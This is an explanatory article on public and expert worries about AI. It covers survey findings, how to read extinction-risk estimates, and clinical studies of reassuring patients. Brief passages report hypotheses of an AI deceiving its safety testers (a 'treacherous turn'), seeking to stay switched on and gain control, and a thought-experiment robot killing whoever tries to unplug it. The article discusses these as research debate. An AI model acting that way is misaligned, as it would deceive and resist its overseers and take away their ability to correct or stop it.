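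The chatbot's follow-up questions drew out answers that would not have come up in a questionnaire. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive. When the chatbot asked what that would allow them to do, some said they wanted to cook with their mother or read more books. These were hopes rather than fears, and asking people about a deeper purpose invites them to give one, even if they had none in mind. But the answers show that a first answer can be incomplete. Interviewees had 2.3 separate concerns on average, so an expert who has dealt with one worry should ask whether there is another.

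### Guessing a worry from who someone is

Travis M. tested whether twelve characteristics, including age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, predicted a person's average concern across the sixteen worries. Together, the characteristics accounted for 8% of the variation. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned. The characteristics were not much better at predicting concern about a single worry. The strongest correlation was 0.25, between spirituality and concern about autonomous weapons.

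Politics was a poor predictor of people's worries in that study, but it may be becoming a better one. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was moving too quickly. In the Associated Press poll, published in October, about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said so.

How much people said they knew about AI was unrelated to how concerned they were. This is more evidence against the deficit model, but it is weak because people judged their own knowledge and only ten of the 403 called themselves experts.

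People who use AI a lot worry less. In the YouGov survey for Anthropic, 54% of those who used AI daily at work were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it. But this may be because enthusiasts are the first to take up a new technology, so trying AI won't necessarily calm a nervous person. Calm users are not necessarily well informed, either. In a 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, using AI seemed to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. Wider use has not calmed the country as a whole. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that more Americans were using chatbots while views of AI leaned negative, even among younger adults.

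A person's job may be a better clue, at least to what they have already seen. Nearly half of the lawyers in Anthropic's interviews had experienced AI's unreliability firsthand. Teachers and academics were at least two and a half times as likely as the average person to have seen someone's thinking skills decline. Among freelance creative workers, 17% said AI had already made their living less secure, and 23% said they had already benefited from it. A freelance translator could be in either group or both.

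A person's particular worry is hard to guess, but someone who is very concerned about one AI risk, such as deepfakes, is probably concerned about others, such as job loss. In Travis M.'s data, the average correlation between two worries was 0.48, and one general factor accounted for about half of the variation in all the ratings. Some of this correlation may arise only because some people choose high numbers on any scale.

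Many people also worry more about others than about themselves. In the same study, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Telling someone who is mainly worried about society that her own job is safe would not address her concern.

### Outside the United States

Most of these surveys are American, and Americans are unusually worried. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries in Pew's comparison. In Anthropic's interviews, about 18% of people in sub-Saharan Africa and 17% in South Asia had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggests that AI may have changed daily work less in poorer regions, and that people there may see new technology as a way to get ahead.

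The kinds of worry also differ by region. Surveillance and privacy worried 17% of Western European interviewees but only 7% of East Asians, who were more likely than average to worry about losing their thinking skills or sense of purpose. Answers based on American polls may therefore not suit a worried parent in Seoul. But all the interviewees had chosen to use Claude, so they may not be typical of their countries.

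### What people notice and what they miss

Asking people what worries them does not reveal the dangers they have never thought of. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, looked for risks that people miss in an August 2025 study of 960 Americans. They wrote 24 short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, based on 12 kinds of failure, and gave each participant one. Some participants read only about a situation, such as asking Waso for nut-free recipes because a friend has an allergy, and had to say what might go wrong. Others also read what did go wrong, such as Waso suggesting a dish containing a cereal with nuts in it.

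Participants who had to imagine the failure mostly thought of bad output. About 27% of their answers mentioned hallucination, which is when a chatbot makes things up, and 28% mentioned output that was poor in other ways. They rarely mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect data, although both are common in reported incidents. Li and colleagues think people notice the failures they run into themselves. They also point out that the scenarios cast participants as Waso's users, which may have kept them from thinking about criminals. The sample was unusually experienced, since 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew study.

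The scenarios also showed that people can think of more risks than they first mention. When Li and colleagues asked about the impact of AI in general, those who saw harm tended to name large social problems, such as job losses and damage to the environment. When given a particular situation, people thought of injuries, lost money and legal trouble. They named much the same risks whether or not they had read about the failure. An expert may therefore learn more by asking "What happens when your son talks to it at night?" than by asking "What worries you about AI?"

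### Whether asking creates worry

If a scenario can bring new risks to mind, asking about worries might also make people more worried. Travis M.'s study partly tested this. A random half of the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each worry. The other half also read a longer description with examples, such as scammers who clone a child's voice to get money from the parents. Average concern was 0.14 points higher on the 0-to-4 scale in the group that read the longer descriptions, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

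The result suggests that adding vivid detail has little effect on people who already know the subject, and 74% of participants claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI. But both groups read about all sixteen worries, so the comparison can't show whether the list itself made people more concerned. Participants also rated their general concern before and after reading the list. That would be a more direct test, but Travis M. does not report whether the ratings changed. A definition on a screen may also alarm people less than a grave question from an expert.

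### Reasons and feelings

Even with an open question, pollsters learn only the reasons people give. Someone who dislikes AI without quite knowing why can still give a pollster a reason, and is likely to pick whatever comes to mind first, perhaps a film or last night's news. Theusch may be afraid of killer robots, or *Terminator* may just be the easiest way to describe a feeling of having no say.

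Anthropic's figures on cognitive dependency show how loosely a worry can be tied to a person's own situation. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependency said that losing access to AI tomorrow would disrupt them significantly, compared with about a third of those who did not worry about it. The worried people may have been thinking of their children or the future, or they may have avoided AI because they were worried.

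Being concerned is also different from being distressed. Anthropic counted people as worried if they were at least "somewhat worried", so the 64% who worry about job loss include both mildly uneasy and desperate people. Landymore's headline calls most Americans "terrified", but the poll result behind it measures how likely people think a catastrophe is. Someone can believe that AI may well destroy humanity without being distressed by it, and someone else can lose sleep over an outcome she knows is unlikely. These two people would need different kinds of help, and choosing it based on how likely they think the outcome is would give each of them the wrong kind.

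## Telling a misunderstanding from a well-founded worry about AI

Once a listener knows what someone fears, they have to work out whether the fear rests on a mistake. A fear usually contains several claims, which need to be checked separately. When the student says that AI is going to kill everyone, he is claiming that a certain kind of system will exist, that it will do something deadly, that nobody will stop it, and that this will happen soon. He may be wrong about one of these and right, or at least not clearly wrong, about the others.

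Listeners should check their own beliefs too, because reassurance can also rest on a mistake. The clearest example of a false claim in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who was playing the subject down. Pinker had written that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects, and that "the concept is barely coherent". Baum points to a survey that had found 45 such projects, and to one at Pinker's own university.

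### Common misunderstandings

The word "AI" covers the chatbot on the son's phone, the software that sorts job applications, and a superintelligence that nobody has built. In *'Scary Robots'*, a UK survey, a quarter of respondents thought it meant robots. A parent who hears that some experts think AI could wipe out humanity may suppose they mean the product his son uses, when the experts mostly mean much more capable systems. Someone whose chatbot has just botched a recipe may make the opposite mistake and dismiss the student's worry about future systems as silly. Asking "Which AI do you mean?" clears up much of this confusion, although the line between current products and those future systems is less clear than it was, because companies now sell systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

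The idea of a robot that wakes up and hates people comes from films. Researchers who fear extinction mostly worry about a capable system that pursues the wrong goal. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares it to construction workers, who kill many ants without having anything against them. Such a system wouldn't need a body, since it could act through laboratory equipment, satellites or the economy. A listener who corrects the film image should not add that computers can never be conscious, because Baum describes a live debate about this. The philosopher John Searle argues that computers can't be conscious and therefore can't be motivated to destroy humanity, while others reply that only a computer's power to affect the world matters.

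A safety test can be misreported as a real attack. Suppose that testers build an imitation of a company's computer network, switch off a model's safeguards and tell it to break in, and it succeeds. The parent may hear that "AI hacked a company". The listener should explain that no real company was involved, but shouldn't dismiss the result as "only a test". If the imitation was realistic, the result is good evidence of what the model can do, though weaker evidence of what would happen on a network with people defending it.

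Dates in AI forecasts are easily misunderstood because people rarely say what is supposed to happen by then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, conducted in autumn 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. The two events sound almost identical, and Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap of about 70 years.

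So the 2047 in "experts say 2047" is the year by which the researchers thought it as likely as not that machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it. It is not a deadline, and it is not a forecast about the translator's own job, which has already changed. Forecasts also go out of date. The 2047 figure had been 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier, and Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had predicted.

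Discussions of AI can also easily leave out the people who fund it, build it and connect it to other things. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *AI Anxiety*, call this sociotechnical blindness. They compare some stories of an AI takeover to a stock exchange where trading programs keep buying and selling after everyone who wanted to make money has gone. They also discuss the researcher Steve Omohundro's scenario in which a chess-playing robot kills the person who tries to unplug it, and ask who gave the robot a knife.

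Part of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous". An engineer may mean only that a program responds to data its programmers did not specify, so they can't predict exactly what it will do. A layperson takes the word to mean that the machine has a will of its own.

Johnson and Verdicchio correct the belief that a particular future is inevitable by pointing out that people still have to decide what to fund, test and connect. They want people to direct their anxiety at whoever makes those decisions. They also accept that badly controlled AI can get out of hand, and that switching it off becomes more disruptive the more people depend on it. For the student, the argument is less comforting than it first sounds, because human decisions are little help if the people who made them did not understand what they were building.

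### What a 5% chance of extinction means

Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of the researchers in their survey how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, so at least half of the researchers said 5% or less and at least half said 5% or more. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, and a few very high answers can raise it a lot. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. If the most worried researcher changes her answer from 60% to 10%, the mean falls to 6.2% and the median stays at 5%.

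Both figures summarize researchers' estimates and don't measure the risk itself. The mean of 16.2% doesn't show that one researcher in six expects extinction, though it is easy to mishear it that way. Someone could correctly quote the 5% to calm the student or the 16.2% to alarm him. The spread of answers is more informative than either number. The middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points, and between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10% or more.

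The wording of the question affected the answers enough that anyone should be cautious about these numbers. Another group of researchers estimated the chance that "human inability to control" advanced AI would lead to the same outcome. Their median was 10% and their mean 19.4%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who had seen the odds of some other rare events gave much lower figures.

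The question also combines two outcomes, extinction and disempowerment. Hamiel objects that being disempowered is quite different from being dead. He considers talk of imminent extinction absurd, but says his own estimate is certainly above zero if disempowerment counts. The student who has read that experts see "a 5% chance of extinction" has read about an estimate that also includes disempowerment.

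### Forecasts that begin with "if"

Kestin and Soares put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard, but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This turned it into a question about a conditional probability, the chance of one thing supposing that another is true. A person's overall estimate depends on how likely she thinks the condition is:

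P(catastrophe) = P(unimpeded) × P(catastrophe if unimpeded) + P(impeded) × P(catastrophe if impeded)

Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 40% if nobody restrains the companies and 5% if somebody does, and that the two cases are equally likely. Her overall estimate is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5%, or 22.5%. She would answer 40% to the Harvard question and 22.5% to the original one without having changed her mind. Kestin and Soares say that the added words may have pushed estimates up, so their audience's answers and the researchers' 5% are not directly comparable.

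People often drop the condition when they repeat a warning. "We will lose control if companies carry on like this" becomes "We will lose control". The original speaker may have given the warning because she hoped companies would change course. A listener can ask anyone who repeats the shorter version whether the original speaker was predicting a loss of control or trying to prevent one.

### False, ambiguous, disputed or well supported

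After this checking, each claim should fall into one of four groups. The claims in the table are invented, but each resembles something a worried person might say.

| Claim | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "An AI hacked a company" (about the simulated test above) | false | no real company was involved |
| "There's a one in five chance of an AI catastrophe within five years." | ambiguous | it depends what counts as a catastrophe and what governments do |
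| "A dangerous AI would pass its safety tests." | disputed among experts | they disagree about whether it could deceive its testers in time |
| "Criminals are using AI fakes to cheat people." | well supported | deepfake fraud is already harming people |

Only a claim in the first group is a misconception. Baum uses the word "misinformation" more broadly, to include claims that may later turn out to be false. He reasons that computers either can be conscious or can't, so one side of that debate must be misinformed. That is true, but it doesn't help in a conversation, because nobody can yet say which side. He also suspects that claims lie on a continuum between clearly true and clearly false, and a listener who sorts every claim into one of four groups will sometimes have to guess.

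The claim about safety tests is the subject of a real dispute. According to Baum, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries about a "treacherous turn", in which a superintelligence tricks its testers into believing that it is safe. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel instead expects a "sordid stumble", in which a system reveals that it is unsafe in tests done before it becomes superintelligent, while it is still too clumsy to deceive people. Either could be right about a particular system, so a listener should not tell the student that his fear about tests is a misunderstanding.

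### "There is nothing to worry about"

Blanket reassurance about AI is hard to defend, even from an expert, because it contradicts most of the researchers who answered the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. In that survey, 70% thought that society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. Asked about eleven possible harms over the next thirty years, 86% said that the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance of extinction.

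A large panel of experts also disagrees with blanket reassurance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study conducted with 272 experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, people give their judgements anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then revise their answers. This gives them a chance to clear up disagreements that come only from reading a definition differently. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to cause harm at various levels of severity over the following five years.

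The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from 24 AI risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts. Under business as usual, the experts put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 were at 5% or more. The chance fell from about 22% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, and by eight points to 9% for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's. Anyone who quotes only the higher figures leaves out the condition that no further measures are taken.

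In the experts' estimates, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy, so a financial disaster that killed nobody would count. The student will probably take the word to mean that everyone dies. Saeri and colleagues contrast this threshold with forecasting tournaments that used one of 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%.

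The panel's percentages are averages of opinion, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating them as real-world frequencies. They also say that the 18 figures do not imply a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because nobody estimated that chance and the risks may well occur together. The experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, and people who choose to work on a risk may think it worse than others do. Even if the true figures were a fifth as high, they would still matter. Saeri and colleagues note that some harms are already happening, with privacy violations, discriminatory output and deepfake fraud hurting people daily. The panel's worries also go well beyond killer machines. Inequality and unemployment together made up one of the five risks that stayed above 10%, which might interest the translator more than the student.

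### Why experts disagree

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from effectively zero, the view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, the estimate of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus gave human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 an average chance of 5%, with AI accounting for about three of those five percentage points.

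Some of this range comes from multiplying probabilities. Suppose extinction requires four things in turn: somebody builds a system far more capable than people, it pursues a goal nobody intended, nobody stops it in time, and its actions kill everyone. An expert who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. At 50% per step the answer is about 6%, and at 10% it is 0.01%. An ordinary difference of opinion about each step can therefore put two experts' conclusions thousands of times apart. It is more useful for a worried person to know which step the experts disagree about than how far apart their final estimates are.

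Field looked for those steps in a survey of 111 people who work on or study AI. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The other saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control. Among all participants, 35% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, while the safety researchers disagreed strongly.

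The least worried participants also knew the least about the ideas behind the worry. Overall, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, as the money-making superintelligence did in Travis M.'s example. Field concludes that better communication should start with such concepts. This looks like the deficit model applied to experts instead of the public, and it has the same weakness, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part, and only about ten participants were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme he belonged to.

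Experts can also appear to disagree because they answered different questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers, 3,718 of whom wrote down the one thing that worried them most. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, and only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the prominence of existential risks in public debate. They also criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as forecasters and for leaving no room for other ways of describing a concern.

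But the two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about criminals. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. The 3% figure also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers, since they counted worries about keeping AI under control (4%) and about people losing their agency (1%) separately. It is fair to say that hardly any researchers put extinction first, but not that hardly any take it seriously.

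### The case against expecting extinction

A sceptic can point out that extinction requires more than a huge disaster, since one that killed a billion people would still leave most of humanity alive. Hamiel suggests asking anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen. He says the usual answer is that a very powerful AI will "figure it out", which he calls magic rather than technology. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. Hamiel replies that somebody would notice a factory running out of control long before then. He also cites analysts at RAND, a US research organisation, who could not show in any of their scenarios that AI could definitely create a threat of extinction. They added that they could not rule it out, but Hamiel says that nobody ever rules out destruction, and that people then mistake this caution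 for evidence.

The sceptic can add that estimates of extinction risk are weak, because no one has a track record of predicting extinctions and the estimates change with the wording of the question. In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) cite a forecasting exercise in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, while superforecasters, people with a strong record on forecasts that can be checked, put it at 0.38%. They conclude that the threat is low, although two of them work for a company that sells AI risk-management services to businesses. Hamiel, by contrast, thinks that AI companies welcome talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful to investors.

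This is a good case against telling the student that he will probably die soon, but a weaker one against the view that extinction is possible and worth preventing. Being unable to say how a stronger opponent will win is poor evidence that it will lose, as in a chess game against a master. The factory example works only if people notice the problem in time, and Bostrom worries that a capable system would hide it. A warning can be true even if companies profit from it. And 0.38% of eight billion people is about 30 million, so someone can accept the superforecasters' figure and still think the risk deserves a lot of attention.

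An honest listener would treat the claim that AI could cause human extinction as disputed. Both the claim that AI will certainly cause human extinction within a few years and the claim that it never could go well beyond what most experts believe.

### What experts wrongly believe about the public

Experts can misjudge the people they are talking to as well as the technology. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), the science-studies scholar Arie Rip examined beliefs that people working on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures, passed around without testing. One was that the public would turn against their field as it had turned against genetically modified food. *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a post about Rip's article on the blog Soft Machines, describes the widespread fear among insiders that a film of Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* would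 set off a major backlash. Rip thought they were projecting onto the public a much greater fear than researchers had measured, and he called this "nanophobia-phobia".

The evidence is mixed on whether the public was in fact calmer than the experts. Big Think describes a survey in which experts worried more than the public about nanotechnology's risks to health and the environment. *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007) reported that in Switzerland the public was more concerned than the experts. Either result is compatible with Rip's point, since people can be more worried than experts and still less worried than experts imagine.

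Many AI researchers hold a similar belief. When Grace and colleagues asked them how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, says that researchers tend to hold a deficit model of the public, which attributes its concerns to a lack of knowledge. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much. *Why They're Worried* (2023), based on interviews with experts who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, describes AI in the public's eyes as "a vaguely but terrifyingly destructive construct". It calls this description a caricature, although most of the experts did see a large gap between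 public understanding and reality.

Researchers and the public disagree less about AI's harms than many researchers suppose. When O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public, both groups chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more about benefits. Over a third of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of researchers. The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from many countries and answered a year later. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) also found practitioners more optimistic than the public. It recommended that the public learn more about AI and that practitioners spend more time finding out what people outside the industry think.

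An expert who expects to correct an exaggerated fear may be talking to someone who sees the same dangers but expects to benefit less. For example, a translator knows roughly what machine translation can do. If she is more worried than the engineer who builds it, that may be because he will earn money from it while she will lose income.

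## Clinical studies of reassurance

Doctors, like AI experts, can misjudge what people are afraid of. *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms* (Weiland, Van de Kraats and colleagues, 2012) describes a study of 13 patients with stomach or bowel trouble with no clear physical cause. The specialists often underestimated how many symptoms the patients had and how much pain they were in. Many patients wanted an operation or a special diet, while many specialists preferred to prescribe medicine or help patients manage their worry. At follow-up, only one of the 13 accepted the diagnosis.

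In a larger study from the same review, researchers followed 110 people with irritable bowel syndrome through a series of hospital appointments. The patients' anxiety and fear of cancer fell. The doctor's correct understanding of what the patient thought was causing the symptoms, and the patient's seeing the same doctor each time, accounted for the change. This comes close to testing the advice to find the specific concern. But the researchers didn't assign some doctors to listen more carefully than others, so patients who were already calming down may have been easier to understand.

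### Four parts of a consultation

*Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions* (Belton, Birkinshaw and Pincus, 2022) reports that researchers had very little evidence on how to reassure people in pain until 2008. That year, Linton and colleagues defined reassurance by the practitioner's aim rather than the result, so by their definition a doctor can reassure a patient who goes home more frightened than before.

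Pincus and colleagues later divided a reassuring consultation into four parts. It begins with data gathering, in which the doctor asks questions and listens, and relationship building, in which the doctor shows interest and empathy. The other two parts are the generic and cognitive reassurance that Holt and Pincus's questionnaire measures. Researchers often group all the parts except cognitive reassurance as affective reassurance, because those parts work mainly on feelings. A doctor who says "you'll be fine" may have spent ten minutes asking about the patient's fears first, unlike someone who gives blanket reassurance about AI.

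Many clinicians cut data gathering short. Belton and colleagues cite classic studies in which clinicians interrupted patients' accounts of their main concerns after about 18 to 23 seconds. In another study, physiotherapists talked for twice as long as their patients in the first appointment.

Joletta Belton was a firefighter and paramedic until a hip injury left her with lasting pain. Clinicians gave her many specific explanations, including a twisted spine, torn cartilage and a joint problem that other clinicians said did not exist. The explanations contradicted one another, and none reassured her. Someone who hears one AI expert explain why a danger is remote and another explain why it is close is in much the same position. Seven years passed before a practitioner asked Belton to tell her own story.

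Belton and colleagues add a fifth part, validation, which means telling patients that you believe them and that distress is normal in their circumstances. With fears about AI, the listener has to separate the feeling from the claim, and can tell the student that his fear is an understandable reaction to what he has read without agreeing that everyone is about to die.

### What patients fear and what eases it

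Giroldi, Veldhuijzen and colleagues (2014), in *Doctor, please tell me it's nothing serious*, filmed appointments with 12 Dutch general practitioners (GPs) and chose 21 in which the GP wanted to reassure the patient. The researchers then visited the patients at home, usually on the same day, and played them the recording. Patients paused it whenever something had changed how worried they felt, and explained what they had been thinking.

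The patients had four core worries: that they had a serious disease, that their health problem would harm them physically, that the treatment would have bad effects, and that the problem would spoil their everyday life. Two patients with the same worry could have different reasons for it. One might fear a serious disease because it ran in the family, and another because an earlier treatment had not worked.

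Five beliefs reassured them:

- I trust my doctor's expertise.
- I have a trusting and supportive relationship with my doctor.
- I do not have a serious disease.
- My problem is harmless or easy to treat.
- My problem will go away, or at least not get worse.

The last three each seemed to counter one or two particular worries. Trust helped mostly indirectly, by making patients more willing to accept what the doctor told them, although a trusting relationship also directly eased worries about everyday life. Giroldi and colleagues point out that a doctor who says the complaint is not serious can fail to reassure a patient whose life it has disrupted. Similarly, the translator might trust an AI researcher completely and believe him that extinction is unlikely, but still not know how she will pay her rent.

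None of the five beliefs directly countered the fear of treatment. Several patients told the interviewers that they worried about the effects of their medication, but none had mentioned this to the doctor. Even patients who had rated their concern as low before the appointment described worries when interviewed.

Patients felt reassured when the doctor told them what he was typing or explained why their symptoms didn't fit a serious disease. Some were also reassured by something as simple as a calm expression or hearing that there was no need to worry. The GPs had grounds for saying this, because they had taken a history and done any examination they needed, and they did not expect to find serious disease in any of the 21 patients.

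The study used 21 people's reports of their own thoughts, so it can't prove that a particular belief calmed anyone. It does give a plausible reason why the same reassuring sentence works for some patients but not others.

### "Something else" and "anything else"

The wording of a doctor's question may affect whether patients voice worries they would otherwise keep to themselves. In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) tested this with 20 family doctors and 224 patients in California and Pennsylvania. Before each appointment, patients listed what they wanted to discuss. Once the patient had described the main problem, half the doctors, chosen at random, asked, "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" The other half asked the same question with "something" in place of "anything".

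Asking the "something" question eliminated 78% of unmet concerns (those that patients had listed but the visit did not cover), compared with appointments in which doctors asked neither question. The "anything" question made no statistically clear difference. *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a US government summary of the trial, reports that among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to the "something" question and 53% to the "anything" question. Visits did not get longer.

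The explanation comes from linguistics. People say "I don't have any pain" but "I have some pain", so "any" leans towards the answer no.

A British trial did not find the same effect. Leydon, Stuart and colleagues (2018), in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, recruited 21 GPs and 320 patients and compared asking about "any other concerns", asking about "some other concerns" and usual practice. The wording seemed to make no difference to how many concerns patients raised. But there was little room for improvement, since only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers went home without raising everything they had planned to. In recordings of doctors who used neither question, about half of the patients brought up a further concern, or said they had a list, without the doctor asking.

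The British trial was a feasibility study, meant to test whether a larger trial was practical, so it doesn't refute the American one. The British doctors asked a slightly different and less natural question, "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?" Leydon and colleagues suspect the timing matters more than the choice of word. Left to themselves, the GPs tended to ask about other concerns late in the appointment, when little time remained to deal with the answer.

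In a conversation about AI, asking "Is there something else?" takes little effort and may help, particularly before the expert starts explaining. Neither trial shows that raising a concern makes a person less worried about it.

### The case for and against generic reassurance

Researchers who study reassurance tend to be critical of kind but empty statements. Pincus, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care*, reviewed studies that followed patients after an appointment. Cognitive reassurance was associated with greater satisfaction and fewer concerns immediately afterwards in eight studies, better symptoms later in seven, and less use of health care in three. In three high-quality studies, patients who had received more affective reassurance had worse symptoms later.

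One explanation, which the psychologists Coia and Morley proposed in 1998, is that generic reassurance works quickly and then wears off. The patient feels better while the doctor is there but learns nothing that would help her understand or control the pain, so she needs the doctor again when it returns. Patients in later interviews also found optimistic statements patronising, and the statements often turned out to be wrong.

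But *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes* (Holt, Mansell and colleagues, 2017), a study by some of the same researchers, complicates this. They asked 318 British patients with low back pain to rate their GP on each of the four parts. Patients who remembered more generic reassurance felt better able to cope after the appointment. Three months later they also had slightly less pain, even after the researchers adjusted for initial pain and other differences.

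The results were less favourable for patients at high psychological risk, meaning those with at least three of four warning signs: anxiety, low mood, fear of physical activity, and a tendency to expect the worst about their pain. More generic reassurance was associated with more depression at three months in these patients, but with less in low-risk patients. Holt and colleagues suggest that the optimistic messages did not address the high-risk patients' catastrophic thinking, or came to seem false when the pain did not improve as much as the patients had hoped.

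Neither result is strong. Only 142 of the 318 patients answered the second questionnaire, and the finding about depression disappeared when the researchers filled in the missing answers statistically. They had not measured depression the same way at the start, so some patients may already have been more depressed. Patients rated their doctors up to a month after the appointment, and those whose backs had improved may have remembered a more encouraging doctor. Doctors may also have been most encouraging to patients they could see were likely to recover. The paper is also inconsistent about cognitive reassurance, which is associated with less pain in the results section and more pain in the discussion.

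Together, the four parts accounted for 69% of the variation in patient satisfaction, but for at most 8% of the variation in any outcome three months later. Patient satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that reassurance has worked, and the same is probably true of an audience's warm thanks after an AI expert's talk.

The study suggests that generic reassurance doesn't always harm people, but it doesn't justify blanket reassurance about AI, because here too the researchers had screened out the serious cases.

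### What a normal test result adds

Doctors sometimes order a test mainly to reassure a patient. *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) combined the results of 14 randomised trials, which included 3,828 patients whose symptoms were unlikely to be serious. In each trial, some patients had an early test, such as an X-ray, a brain scan or an endoscopy (a camera passed into the stomach), and others did not.

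The tests did little to reassure patients. In the three trials that measured worry about illness, the longer-term odds ratio was 0.87, where 1 means testing made no difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.39, so the data are consistent with either a useful reduction in worry or a moderate increase. Testing had no effect on general anxiety in two trials or on whether symptoms persisted in ten. After Rolfe and Burton excluded two unusual trials, patients who had been tested made slightly fewer later visits to the doctor. Doctors would have to test 16 people with indigestion, or 26 with back pain, to prevent one visit.

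Some of the untested patients later had the test, which would hide part of any benefit. A trial of brain scans for headache found that a scan reduced worry more in very anxious patients. So the results show only that a normal test adds little reassurance, on average, to seeing a doctor, and it may still reassure some patients.

Rolfe and Burton think patients do feel relief, but only briefly. Most of the trials they reviewed measured worry weeks or months after a normal result, while in other studies it came back within hours. In *Opening Pandora's box* (1996), McDonald, Daly and colleagues interviewed patients after an ultrasound scan of the heart. All ten who had come because of symptoms were still anxious about their hearts after a normal result and a doctor's reassurance.

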